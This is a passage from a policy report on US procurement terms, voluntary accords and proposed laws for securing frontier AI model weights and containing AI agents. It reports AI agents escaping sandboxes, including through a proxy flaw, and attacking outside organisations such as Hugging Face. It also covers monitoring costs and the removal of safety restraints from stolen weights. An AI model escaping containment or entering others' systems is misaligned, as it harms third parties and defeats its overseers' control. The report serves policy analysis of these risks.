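Section 1513 requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of cyber and physical security practices for AI systems, then amend the department's purchasing rules, "or take other similar action", so that contractors have to follow it. Until the Secretary takes that second step, the section binds the department but adds no duty to any developer's contract.

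In one respect, the scope is wider than that of the state laws. It covers model weights, source code, training data and details of the methods and algorithms used to develop a system, so it includes the algorithmic insights that SB 53 leaves out. It applies to companies that store or host a system as well as those that develop it. But it covers only systems that the department acquires. A research model that a developer never sells would probably not be covered, unless the developer used it to build one that the department buys.

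Congress set security goals for the framework and left the department to choose the specific controls. Security must be proportional to the risk that theft or tampering would pose to national security or foreign policy. The strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that of national security systems, a legal category that includes intelligence, weapons and military command systems. The framework must cover insider threats, poisoned data, tampering, theft, continuous monitoring and incident reporting. The text doesn't require a particular sandbox, a two-person rule or a trusted execution environment.

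The department must build on existing standards as far as possible, including its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which it uses to check contractors' security. This spares contractors a second compliance system. But the certification mainly protects government information on contractors' computers, so the department would have to add rules for problems such as a 2-terabyte file of model weights leaving the network. The Secretary must also weigh the benefits of each requirement against the harm of slowing AI development. This gives developers a legal basis for opposing the more disruptive controls.

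Section 1512 covers the department's own use of AI and requires a security and governance policy for all its AI systems, addressing risks such as counterfeit parts, jailbreaks and unauthorised access, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* gives the deadline as 180 days, which ended on 16 June 2026 if counted from enactment.

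A status update on section 1513 was due to the congressional defence committees on the same day. The section doesn't require the department to publish the update, and it sets no deadline for the framework or the new purchasing rule. In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service described implementation as a matter for congressional oversight and mentioned no completed framework. There is little public evidence about progress since then, so a developer can't safely assume that a binding defence clause exists.

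Two other sections could supply material for contract security terms. Section 1534 creates a task force to set standard requirements for the department's AI sandboxes, though the department uses these for its own experiments and training. Section 6601 has the National Security Agency write guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by hostile states. Such guidance isn't binding by itself, but a contracting officer can make it binding by citing it in a contract.

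It is unclear whether the act for fiscal 2027 will contain a successor. A subcommittee draft from the House Armed Services Committee proposes near-real-time monitoring on at least three more weapon platforms. That would strengthen the department's own equipment, but it is no substitute for rules on how AI companies protect their models.

### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other federal agencies can buy through. Its AI clause has been in force since 19 October 2026.

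GSA's first draft, in March, would have banned AI components made or controlled by non-US entities, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). GSA dropped the ban in a second draft in June and took comments until 3 August, according to its notice *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). GSA issued the final text on 28 September.

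GSA adopted the clause as a class deviation, which lets it depart from its regulations without first completing a formal rulemaking. The clause remains policy until GSA withdraws it or writes it into the regulations after public comment (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It goes into new GSA solicitations, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*.

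The clause applies when a large language model is a material feature of what the government is buying and government data goes into or comes out of the model. It generally doesn't cover a contractor that uses a chatbot only for its own office work. The table shows how the clause fills each of the roles described above. The encryption and logging terms come from ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026), and the forms of evidence come from the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

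| Part of the contract | What the GSA clause provides |
|---|---|
| Specified controls | Encrypted transmission, audit logs, separation from other customers' data, and storage on agreed premises or in government-approved cloud services |
| Evidence | Subcontractors' attestations and records of the contractor's checks on them |
| Right to check | Automated government assessments of the model, including for safety |
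| Notice | 72 hours for material violations and for security incidents that may affect government data, with daily updates on incidents; seven days for changes that materially weaken the model's guardrails |
| Remedy | The government may suspend use of the model at any time; after termination for cause, the contractor may owe decommissioning costs of up to 25% of the order |
| Flow-down | Terms pass to subcontractors that handle government data while designing, developing, deploying or operating the system |

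Some of these terms are easy to test. An auditor can check whether a cloud service has government approval, and timestamps can show whether a notice took more than 72 hours. Others leave more room for argument. The contractor must use "best efforts" when checking subcontractors, and the deadline for reporting a violation starts to run only when the contractor has actual knowledge of the violation, so a company that doesn't look may never have to report.

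According to Mondaq, the clause overrides the contractor's own commercial terms. A developer therefore can't use its standard terms of service to avoid the 72-hour notice. GSA lets contractors that already send incident reports under other federal rules use the same report, if it has substantially the same information and the contracting officer gets it at the same time.

The clause's main weakness for frontier model security is that it protects government data rather than the model itself. If a thief copied the weights of an unreleased model without touching that data, the clause would not require the developer to notify GSA of the incident. It also usually would not cover an agent that attacked another company from a separate research network. The clause does help trace agents that the government uses, because the contractor must provide, through an audit trail, a summary of the steps the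 system records.

The flow-down rule also applies only to companies that receive government data. Nvidia had argued for this over the summer, and it is reasonable for privacy, because a company that never receives the data can't leak it. But a developer may have no obligations under the clause if another company runs the model and keeps all government data on servers the developer can't access. The Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) warns that a contractor remains responsible even if it doesn't control the model, and may depend on the model's provider to learn of incidents. A careful contractor would have to negotiate its own incident-notice term with the developer.

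### Cloud hosts, evaluators, customers and insurers

Private contracts can cover the weights directly, but public evidence of their terms is patchy. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to enforce licences that extend their security controls to any organisation distributing their models, and to separate the provider's access from the distributor's. This advice shows what the industry considers good practice, but not what the large cloud hosts have agreed to, such as who may open the weights or whether the developer can inspect the data centre.

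In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic offered their models to federal agencies through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds while seeking their own government security approval, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*. This arrangement gave agencies some assurance about the cloud service but much less about the developers' research networks, where other copies of the same weights might be stored.

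The Forum recommends a clearly defined policy on how outside evaluators may use a model. The published terms of OpenAI's agreement with Apollo, described earlier, deal mostly with access and publication. After the Irregular incident, terms on how an evaluator must isolate a model would be at least as important, but it is unclear how common they are.

Large customers have bargaining power but less reason to use it to protect model weights. A bank that buys a chatbot will want a promise that its own records stay private. But the chatbot still works if someone steals the weights, so the bank may prefer a lower price to a stricter rule about who can copy them. One published term, the liability clause in OpenAI's cyber access programme, protects the developer instead.

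An insurer could make a security control a condition of cover, charge more if the developer lacks it, or refuse to pay if the developer lied about having it. These terms would also reach companies that sell nothing to the government. But insurers base prices on past losses, and frontier AI has produced few incidents. An insurer also pays only up to the policy's limit. A $100 million policy would leave 90% of a $1 billion loss uninsured, so the insurer would have little reason to pay for precautions against losses above the limit. It is unclear whether insurers already require such controls of frontier developers.

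### Testing agreements and the White House Accord

The government also asks developers for promises that it cannot enforce. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI already had such agreements, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). Participation is voluntary, despite the article's title. The tests can still improve security. Earlier tests with Anthropic revealed ways around the model's safeguards, and the company then fixed the weaknesses.

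In June President Trump signed an executive order asking developers for up to 30 days' access before release. An earlier draft had asked for 90, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The White House finalised the testing framework by the start of August but kept it confidential, and as of September had given no date for releasing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the test results or say who took part.

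Some secrecy about a model's weaknesses is justified, but publishing the review criteria would be less risky than disclosing those weaknesses. Without the criteria, outsiders can't tell whether reviewers examine how a developer protects its weights or only what the model can do. They also can't tell whether a company that fails a test has to change anything. Altman said OpenAI had submitted Astra and called the process productive, but neither remark describes the standard the model had to meet.

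The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, is at least public. The signatories were senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes a one-page document with four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor models and keep them from hacking into systems unintentionally
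- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that receives the reports

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court as a contract. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the Accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method. Two companies could therefore both claim to comply after audits of very different depth.

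The chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. This matters for the security of model weights because both companies host other developers' models on their clouds.

The Accord could gain legal force later, since its text allows its measures to become laws or regulations. An agency could give it legal force sooner by requiring the developer, as a term of purchase, to hand over the external auditor's report. A signatory that falsely tells the public it follows the Accord might also face a claim for misleading the public, like the one California has brought against OpenAI. The confidential framework is harder to enforce, because outsiders cannot compare a company's conduct with a standard they haven't seen.

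### Refusing the terms and checking compliance

Security terms in a contract bind only companies that want the business. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $50 million government contract is worth 0.25% of sales. The developer might reasonably give up the contract if its security terms would slow research across the whole company. A start-up that sells nothing to the government, or a developer that runs its own data centres and buys no insurance, may never face such terms.

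Anthropic has already refused a government term, though not one about security. GSA added the company's products to the federal purchasing schedule in August 2025. In early 2026, Anthropic rejected a Pentagon demand to allow use of its model for "all lawful purposes", and federal agencies were ordered to stop using its technology, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. The Pentagon also labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which a federal judge later called "Orwellian", according to SecureWorld.

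The dispute shows that the government will sometimes drop a leading supplier, which makes its threats to do so more credible. It also shows that procurement is an awkward tool for security, because the government can put unrelated demands in the same contract, and a developer that rejects them also escapes the security terms. Separating security requirements from disputes about how the government may use a model would reduce this problem.

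Even a buyer that wants to check compliance may be unable to. Few agencies have staff who can test a hypervisor or review a key management service, and under the GSA clause a contractor can support its claims with attestations from its own subcontractors. The government's right to run automated assessments helps it check the model's behaviour, but an agency cannot learn from prompting a model how many people can copy its weights. For that it needs access to the developer's systems, or a report from someone who has had such access.

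## The arguments for and against new federal requirements

Contract terms bind only the companies that want the business, and nobody can enforce a voluntary accord against a company that drops it. Supporters of a federal statute want Congress to reach every frontier developer, whether or not it sells to the government. Their economic argument has three premises:

1. When someone steals a frontier model, or an agent escapes, people outside the company get hurt.
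2. The developer doesn't pay for all of that harm.
3. A company that slows down to secure its systems loses ground to rivals that don't.

If all three are true, developers will spend less on security than the public would choose, and no company can correct this alone.

### Harm to outsiders

The first premise is easy to defend for escapes, because outsiders have already dealt with several. Hugging Face investigated an intrusion, Services Australia took a health portal offline, and a malicious package from one of Anthropic's tests ran on 15 systems. The damage so far is modest. The law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that the incidents disclosed by the leading labs have caused no widespread deaths and no damage above $1 billion.

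The premise depends more on prediction in the case of theft. In a contest essay, Xavi, Peterson and Illies argue that a thief with the weights can train away a model's safety restraints cheaply and quickly. They cite a 2023 demonstration on Llama 2, a far weaker model than today's. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin considers it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies, but this is a suspicion rather than a documented case.

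The harm from a theft also depends on what the thief could have had anyway. A stolen model adds little danger if it is only slightly better than one anybody can download, but an unreleased model with unusual hacking skills and its refusals already removed could add a great deal. This favours a narrow duty that covers the most capable models and their most sensitive variants.

### Who bears the loss

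Opponents of new rules can reply that developers already have strong commercial reasons to protect their weights, since a model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Companies spend money on this protection without a federal order. METR found measures for weight security in all twelve safety policies it compared. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), an action plan from April, also describes the company's own defences. According to Cyber Security News, these include tighter internal access, separation of sensitive environments, stronger supply-chain security and a search for unusual behaviour by insiders.

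A security measure can be worth its cost to society but not to the developer, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a measure costs $50 million a year and cuts the annual chance of theft from 5% to 3%. A theft would cost the developer $1 billion and everyone else $9 billion. The measure saves the developer an expected 0.02 × $1 billion, or $20 million a year, so the developer has no financial reason to buy it. It saves society as a whole an expected 0.02 × $10 billion, or $200 million a year, which is four times its cost.

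If the developer's own loss were $3 billion, the measure would save it $60 million a year. The developer would then buy the measure voluntarily, and a law would add nothing. Commercial incentives should therefore lead developers to adopt cheap measures against common thieves, but not expensive ones that mostly benefit the public.

In practice, developers have been slow even with measures they could adopt quickly, including the seven that RAND called urgent in 2024.

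The developer's loss from theft also depends on who steals the model. A competitor that copies it can take the developer's customers. An intelligence service that quietly uses the copy for hacking may do the developer no harm that it notices. When a model escapes, most of the direct damage is to other people's computers. The developer loses some reputation and may face a lawsuit, but it keeps the model.

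Congress could shift more of the loss to developers without requiring any security measures. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two bills that would let people sue developers over hacking incidents: the AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, and Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act. If outsiders could recover the full $9 billion in the example, the developer would count it as its own cost and buy the security measure.

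Liability probably works better for escapes than for theft, because the responsible developer is easier to identify. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face's logs recorded what they did, and OpenAI acknowledged that the agents were its own. But someone harmed with the help of stolen weights may never learn which model the attacker used. Liability is also less effective for the largest disasters, because a court can't collect more than a company has.

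President Trump said in September that current authorities already provide adequate tools to regulate and prosecute technology companies, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). California's suit against OpenAI will test how far older law can go, at least in one state.

### Losing ground to rivals

The policy paper *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* lists competitive pressure among the weaknesses of self-regulation. In an illustration with invented figures, two rival companies can each pause for six weeks to improve their security. A pause would cost a company $100 million in lost work but prevent breaches that would cost it $200 million. If only one company paused, however, customers worth $500 million would move to its rival.

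If two rival companies both pause, each gains $100 million, and if neither does, nothing changes. If only one pauses, it loses $400 million and its rival gains $500 million. Each company does better by rushing, whatever the other does, so neither pauses. A rule that made both pause would leave each $100 million better off.

Real companies don't always behave like this. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026). OpenAI also stopped its frontier training for part of September. But both delays followed months of embarrassing incidents, and Amodei announced Anthropic's while asking for legislation. Companies have no reason to publish how much security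 work they skip when there are fewer incidents, so it is hard to know.

A federal duty might also slow American developers while leaving foreign ones free to rush. Senate Majority Leader John Thune says Congress can set guardrails without harming the country's ability to stay ahead in the AI race. He has a good case on theft, at least, because a foreign rival that can copy American model weights benefits from American progress. A few weeks spent securing the weights may therefore protect the lead better than a few more weeks of training.

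### What the proposals would require

Most federal proposals focus more on what a model can do than on how its developer guards it. One example is the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a model before release. The agency would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to check whether the model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, but a model that passed could still be stolen.

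OpenAI called for mandatory national requirements in September and followed with a blueprint in October. Its September framework included testing standards, independent audits and incident reporting, according to the newsletter AI Central. How much the framework would improve the security of model weights depends on whether auditors examine a developer's systems or only its models.

Anthropic has shared a draft bill with members of Congress. According to a summary by Baker Botts, the bill would require developers to test for serious risks, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Evaluators registered with the department would review each developer regularly and report certain imminent risks within 72 hours. The summary does not mention any specific security controls.

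The June framework behind the draft has two financial tests, and a company that trains very large models is covered if it meets either one. Its annual AI revenue must exceed $500 million, or its annual AI research budget must exceed $1 billion. The spending test would close a gap in California's law, which does not cover a start-up with rich investors but few customers.

Under Anthropic's draft, only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. It would need to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape. That power is suited to stopping a dangerous release but does little about theft, since a court order to stop using a model has no effect on a stolen copy.

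Amodei's outline of 30 November would go further by requiring risk assessments before a company trains a model or uses it internally, the stage at which the July agents escaped. He also suggests evaluators with "employee-like access" and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model is used to help build its successor.

Senate negotiators are considering a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others. According to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks". The commerce secretary could demand proof of reasonable steps and send government auditors to test products. Reuters could not determine what would count as reasonable. If the duty covers only finished products, it may miss research models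 that a company never sells.

Unlike the proposals described so far, the November document *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) clearly makes protection against theft part of the inspection. It names no author, so readers can't weigh who stands behind it. Under its plan, federal agencies would publish a scale of AI hazard levels within six months, each with its own required safeguards, much as the government already classifies nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to models and facilities, and test whether the safeguards match each model's risk and protect it from theft and misuse.

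That plan's explicit penalties cover only AI in high-risk military and intelligence work, so it is unclear what an examiner could do to a developer that does no such work. The six-month timeline is also optimistic, given how much RAND's experts disagreed about the measures needed at the higher security levels.

Three other bills have more momentum. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use and before release, and would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties.

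| Proposal | Main requirements that bear on security | Who checks | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September framework | Testing standards, incident reports | Independent auditors | Company proposal, with a blueprint in October |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Safety plans, risk tests, incident reports | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Early draft, shared privately with Congress |
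| Senate duty of care | Reasonable steps against catastrophic risks | Commerce secretary and government auditors | Under negotiation in September |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Safeguards matched to a hazard level, including against theft | Federal examiners inside companies | Published outline, not a bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Government safety standards, liability to third parties | Government evaluators inside companies | Bipartisan discussion draft |
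| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | Independent verification organisations | New Senate bill |
| FRONTIER Act | Incident reports and audits, without binding safety standards | Independent verification organisations | Revised without its original Republican co-author |

Some legislators consider all of this too mild. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists. According to Crowell & Moring, one criterion in the bill's definition of superintelligence is the ability to enter secured systems without authorisation, which is roughly what OpenAI's agents did in July. Existing models would still need to be secured even if more powerful ones were banned.

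### Votes and state law

None of the mandatory federal proposals had become law by late November, according to Tam's *United States*, a guide to the emerging rules. The midterm elections changed their prospects. From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Thune and Ted Cruz, the two Republicans leading the duty-of-care talks, will lose control of the Senate floor and the Commerce Committee, respectively.

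Trump has suggested that he wouldn't sign a bill with new rules for AI. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes, so a bill that every Democrat supported would still need 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks a strong bill would struggle to get those votes. He is more hopeful about weight security on its own, because nobody in Congress wants China to hold stolen American models. Congress could, for example, require companies to secure their model weights before they train anything more powerful.

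Legislators could also add such a rule to the defence bill, which Congress has to pass every year. Several are already trying to use that bill to restrict chip exports, and a clause on model weights would suit it too.

Even without a statute, the White House is putting some pressure on frontier developers. Hashim and colleagues report that its "SI Force" has given them until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The Accord the developers signed in September isn't legally enforceable, so the penalty for missing the deadline is unclear.

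Any federal statute also has to settle whether it overrides state law. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) sets out a framework of six principles that Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's top Democrat, published in October. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) replied in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI* that a federal framework must override state laws because a patchwork is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating".

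A coalition that includes Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies wants a federal minimum that states may exceed, according to the letter of 16 September published by ARI (2026). The patchwork of state laws is still small, since the three laws share most of their wording. None of the three main bills would override stronger state laws, so the coalition's position appears to be prevailing for now.

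### Naming the control or naming the result

After the Hugging Face attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add language on AI containment to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Congress could prescribe specific controls, as in this invented clause: "Developers shall run cyber evaluations in virtual machines with no direct internet connection." Or it could specify the outcome developers must work toward, as in this one, also invented: "Developers shall take reasonable steps to keep models from entering other people's systems."

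An inspector can check the prescriptive clause in an afternoon, but it might not have stopped the July attack. AI Central reports that the agents got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in an internal proxy, a server that passes on network requests. A sandbox with no direct connection can still have a way out through a proxy.

The clause would also become outdated. OpenAI found ways out of virtual machines in tests in autumn 2026, yet a company that used virtual machines would still comply. Its security team would have to keep paying for the required control while arguing for money to build something better, and some managers would do only what the law requires. Congress would have to pass another bill to change the requirement. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage, whereas OpenAI redesigned its containment more than once between July and November.

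The outcome clause doesn't go out of date, but it is hard to enforce before something goes wrong. If a regulator says a company's precautions are unreasonable, the company's experts will say they are reasonable, and the law gives the judge no standard for deciding who is right.

Regulators would struggle to verify compliance with a numerical outcome from theft records, even though such a requirement looks more precise. Suppose the law required each company to keep its annual risk of weight theft below 1%. A company with a true risk of 25% a year would still have a 5.6% chance of going ten years without a theft (0.75¹⁰). To show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1%, a regulator would need about 300 company-years without a theft. With six companies of equal risk, that would take 50 years, even if every theft were detected.

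The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, favours grounding the law in established practice, such as sandboxed and monitored testing. Engineers already know how to do these things, inspectors can ask for the records, and a company can't easily claim that the requirement is impossible. This approach would also have addressed the clearest failure of the summer. OpenAI had a sandbox in July but didn't monitor the evaluations in which the agents escaped, which would have been unlawful under a duty to monitor every such test.

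Established practice can be too weak, however. OpenAI says it had tested its sandbox before the attack, so the company could have argued that it met the standard of the time. If the law bases its standard on common industry practice, a few large developers can also lower that standard by all neglecting the same safeguard.

A sensible compromise would put the goal in the statute and let an agency publish and update the tests for meeting it. The rule could require that code in a sandbox has no way to send data to an unapproved address, and that testers with an equally capable model have tried to find a way to do so. Developers could then use any technology that passes. Gottheimer's Stop Rogue AI Act would take a similar approach by directing NIST to maintain standards for the secure use of AI agents. The weakness of this approach is speed, since NIST has not yet published even a draft project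 description for its work on agent identity.

### Companies writing their own rules

The newsletter AI Central objects that the companies whose engineering failures prompted the new rules have largely written the response to those failures. In one week of September, OpenAI called for federal requirements, Anthropic published a 154-page report on misuse, and Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. AI Central argues that binding federal regulation serves these companies' interests, partly because they can afford the lawyers and compliance staff it requires.

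Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits described the July incident as "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". AI Central points out that none of the proposed remedies (audits, embedded evaluators and duties of care) deals directly with how to build a sandbox, how to find and fix flaws in internal systems, or when a company may run a dangerous test with its safeguards off.

The technical complaint is the stronger of the two. An auditor who checks whether a company held its monthly risk meeting would not have found the flawed proxy. But a duty of care could cover engineering decisions if a regulator or court asked whether it was reasonable to run those tests unmonitored. An auditor with the right skills could also try to break out of the sandbox. Congress would have to write that test into the auditor's instructions, because a company that chooses its own audit may choose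 an easier one.

Such gaps also have causes other than industry influence. Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) describes penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency shutdown order. But the bill covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", in systems that the company offers to others. The attack began inside a test, mostly with a model that OpenAI had never released, so the bill would probably not have covered the incident that prompted it.

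The companies can reply that they are asking for rules that would bind them. Amodei's outline would let the government block unsafe models, including his own company's, and OpenAI has dropped its opposition to four California bills. The companies can also point to their expertise. The Frontier Model Forum argues that conventional security practices are necessary but need additions designed for the particular risks of frontier AI. Few people outside the developers have dealt with those risks at full scale, so a legislature that refused to listen to them would probably write worse rules.

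That is a good reason to let companies propose technical standards, but not to let them decide which standards apply. The coalition that wrote to the Senate in September makes the same distinction, and wants the government to set the standards and require independent audits.

The companies' plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI does not meet that criterion. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the labs initially wanted federal oversight. They are now going ahead without it and hope to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 (The Information, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*).

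Advocates of industry self-regulation take as their model the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American brokers. FINRA can fine brokers and expel them, and it works under a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Most firms that sell securities to the public have to join. An AI body without government oversight could still write useful technical standards, probably faster than the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). But a developer could leave when a standard became inconvenient, and no public official could overrule the members if they set a standard too low.

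## What the controls cost and who pays

The developer pays for the equipment and staff needed to meet the standard, whoever sets it, and its research may slow down. Tighter secrecy makes a model harder for outsiders and ordinary employees to examine. The expense may keep smaller companies from competing at all.

### Equipment and staff

There appears to be no public figure for any frontier developer's total spending on protecting its models. The available figures cover single controls. In the TEE tests described earlier, for example, output fell by about 1% to 48%, depending largely on the software.

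OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring requires roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored, though this varies widely between workloads. At that rate, monitoring models that run on 10,000 accelerators would require about 2,000 more.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day through coding agents, at the prices customers pay. If monitoring costs 20% as much as the inference it covers, monitoring all of this use would add roughly $120 a day per researcher, or $30,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI's own cost is probably lower, because its prices presumably include a margin.

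Computing power is also scarce. In September, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was using so much capacity, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Accelerators used to monitor Astra cannot serve customers at the same time, but OpenAI still monitors it whenever customers let it use tools, at what the company calls "significant compute cost".

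Customers bear some of the burden too. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the safety checks will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. If a false alarm halts a security firm's overnight job, the firm loses the night's work.

### Delay during OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are the best public evidence of how security work delays research. The table combines the company's own accounts with The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

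| Date in 2026 | What stopped | What resumed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July | The container service used for training, and frontier-model runs in research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access | A limited way to run code fairly soon, then other workloads one at a time |
| Two weeks after the Hugging Face incident | Reinforcement learning on the newest models intended for release | Smaller-scale work under stricter controls |
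| 7 August | Astra work outside the most secure research environments | Workloads that had moved to those environments, with safety and alignment work given priority |
| Until 28 August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | That run, though some smaller experiments were still on hold on 1 September |
| 20 September to 1 October | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | Both, with internet access barred |

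The largest run restarted 39 days after the container shutdown, but OpenAI kept some of the affected computers in use. In the week after the 7 August restrictions, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the decrease.

These percentages imply that Astra-class models had used about a quarter of the computing power in the workloads OpenAI analysed, and that total use fell by only about 2%. The restrictions therefore mostly changed which models researchers worked on.

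That 2% understates the losses from the summer's changes. OpenAI's comparison starts in early August, after the container shutdown had already caused what the company calls a sharp decline in training compute. The substitute experiments may also have been less valuable than the Astra work they replaced.

OpenAI says the new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but in its posts on the pauses it gives no dollar figure and doesn't claim to have lost ground to rivals. Chief executive Sam Altman told TIME that safety mattered more than any company's momentum, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI slows the frontier to regain control*. He also said the company had moved a significant amount of computing power and many researchers to alignment and monitoring.

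Security controls may put developers at a competitive disadvantage. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had said days earlier that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. The two companies could therefore have had different release schedules while both prepared to go public. In September, Altman discussed a coordinated slowdown with his staff, which suggests that he saw a disadvantage in slowing down alone. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the Trump administration makes a similar argument about countries, because it expects China to keep going if the United States pauses.

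Slowing down can also help a company keep its staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the pause. The company had already lost its head of safety systems and several other senior safety or ethics staff.

### Building a control in or adding it later

The pauses show that adding security after an incident holds up research while the company investigates, repairs and redesigns its systems. OpenAI, for example, had to remove shared services that might be vulnerable. A company that requires isolation from the start can write its software to run in the sandbox and avoid much of that work.

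An example with partly invented figures shows why a company might still wait. Suppose a control slows research by 2%, or about 7 days a year. A company that builds it in from the start loses 22 days over three years. Another company goes without the control for a year, then has an incident. It loses 25 days to pauses, as long as OpenAI's two-week and 11-day pauses combined, and 15 more to the control over the next two years, for a total of 40. Without the incident, it would have avoided the pauses and lost less time than the first company.

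The company that waits loses nothing if the incident never happens. If we count only the company's own research time, waiting loses less on average unless the chance of an incident is above about 55%. This calculation leaves out lawsuits and the harm to organisations like Hugging Face. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and those organisations also spent time investigating the reports.

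The cost of the pauses is therefore a poor estimate of the cost of a law requiring the same controls in advance. But building controls in early doesn't rule out later pauses. The September escape happened after OpenAI had spent the summer strengthening its research environments. A company that starts early may also spend money on the wrong controls.

### What SL5 would demand

The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach RAND's highest security level within six months of deciding to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft of the requirements published in March, concentrates on preparations that take years. Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft, though they don't necessarily endorse all of it.

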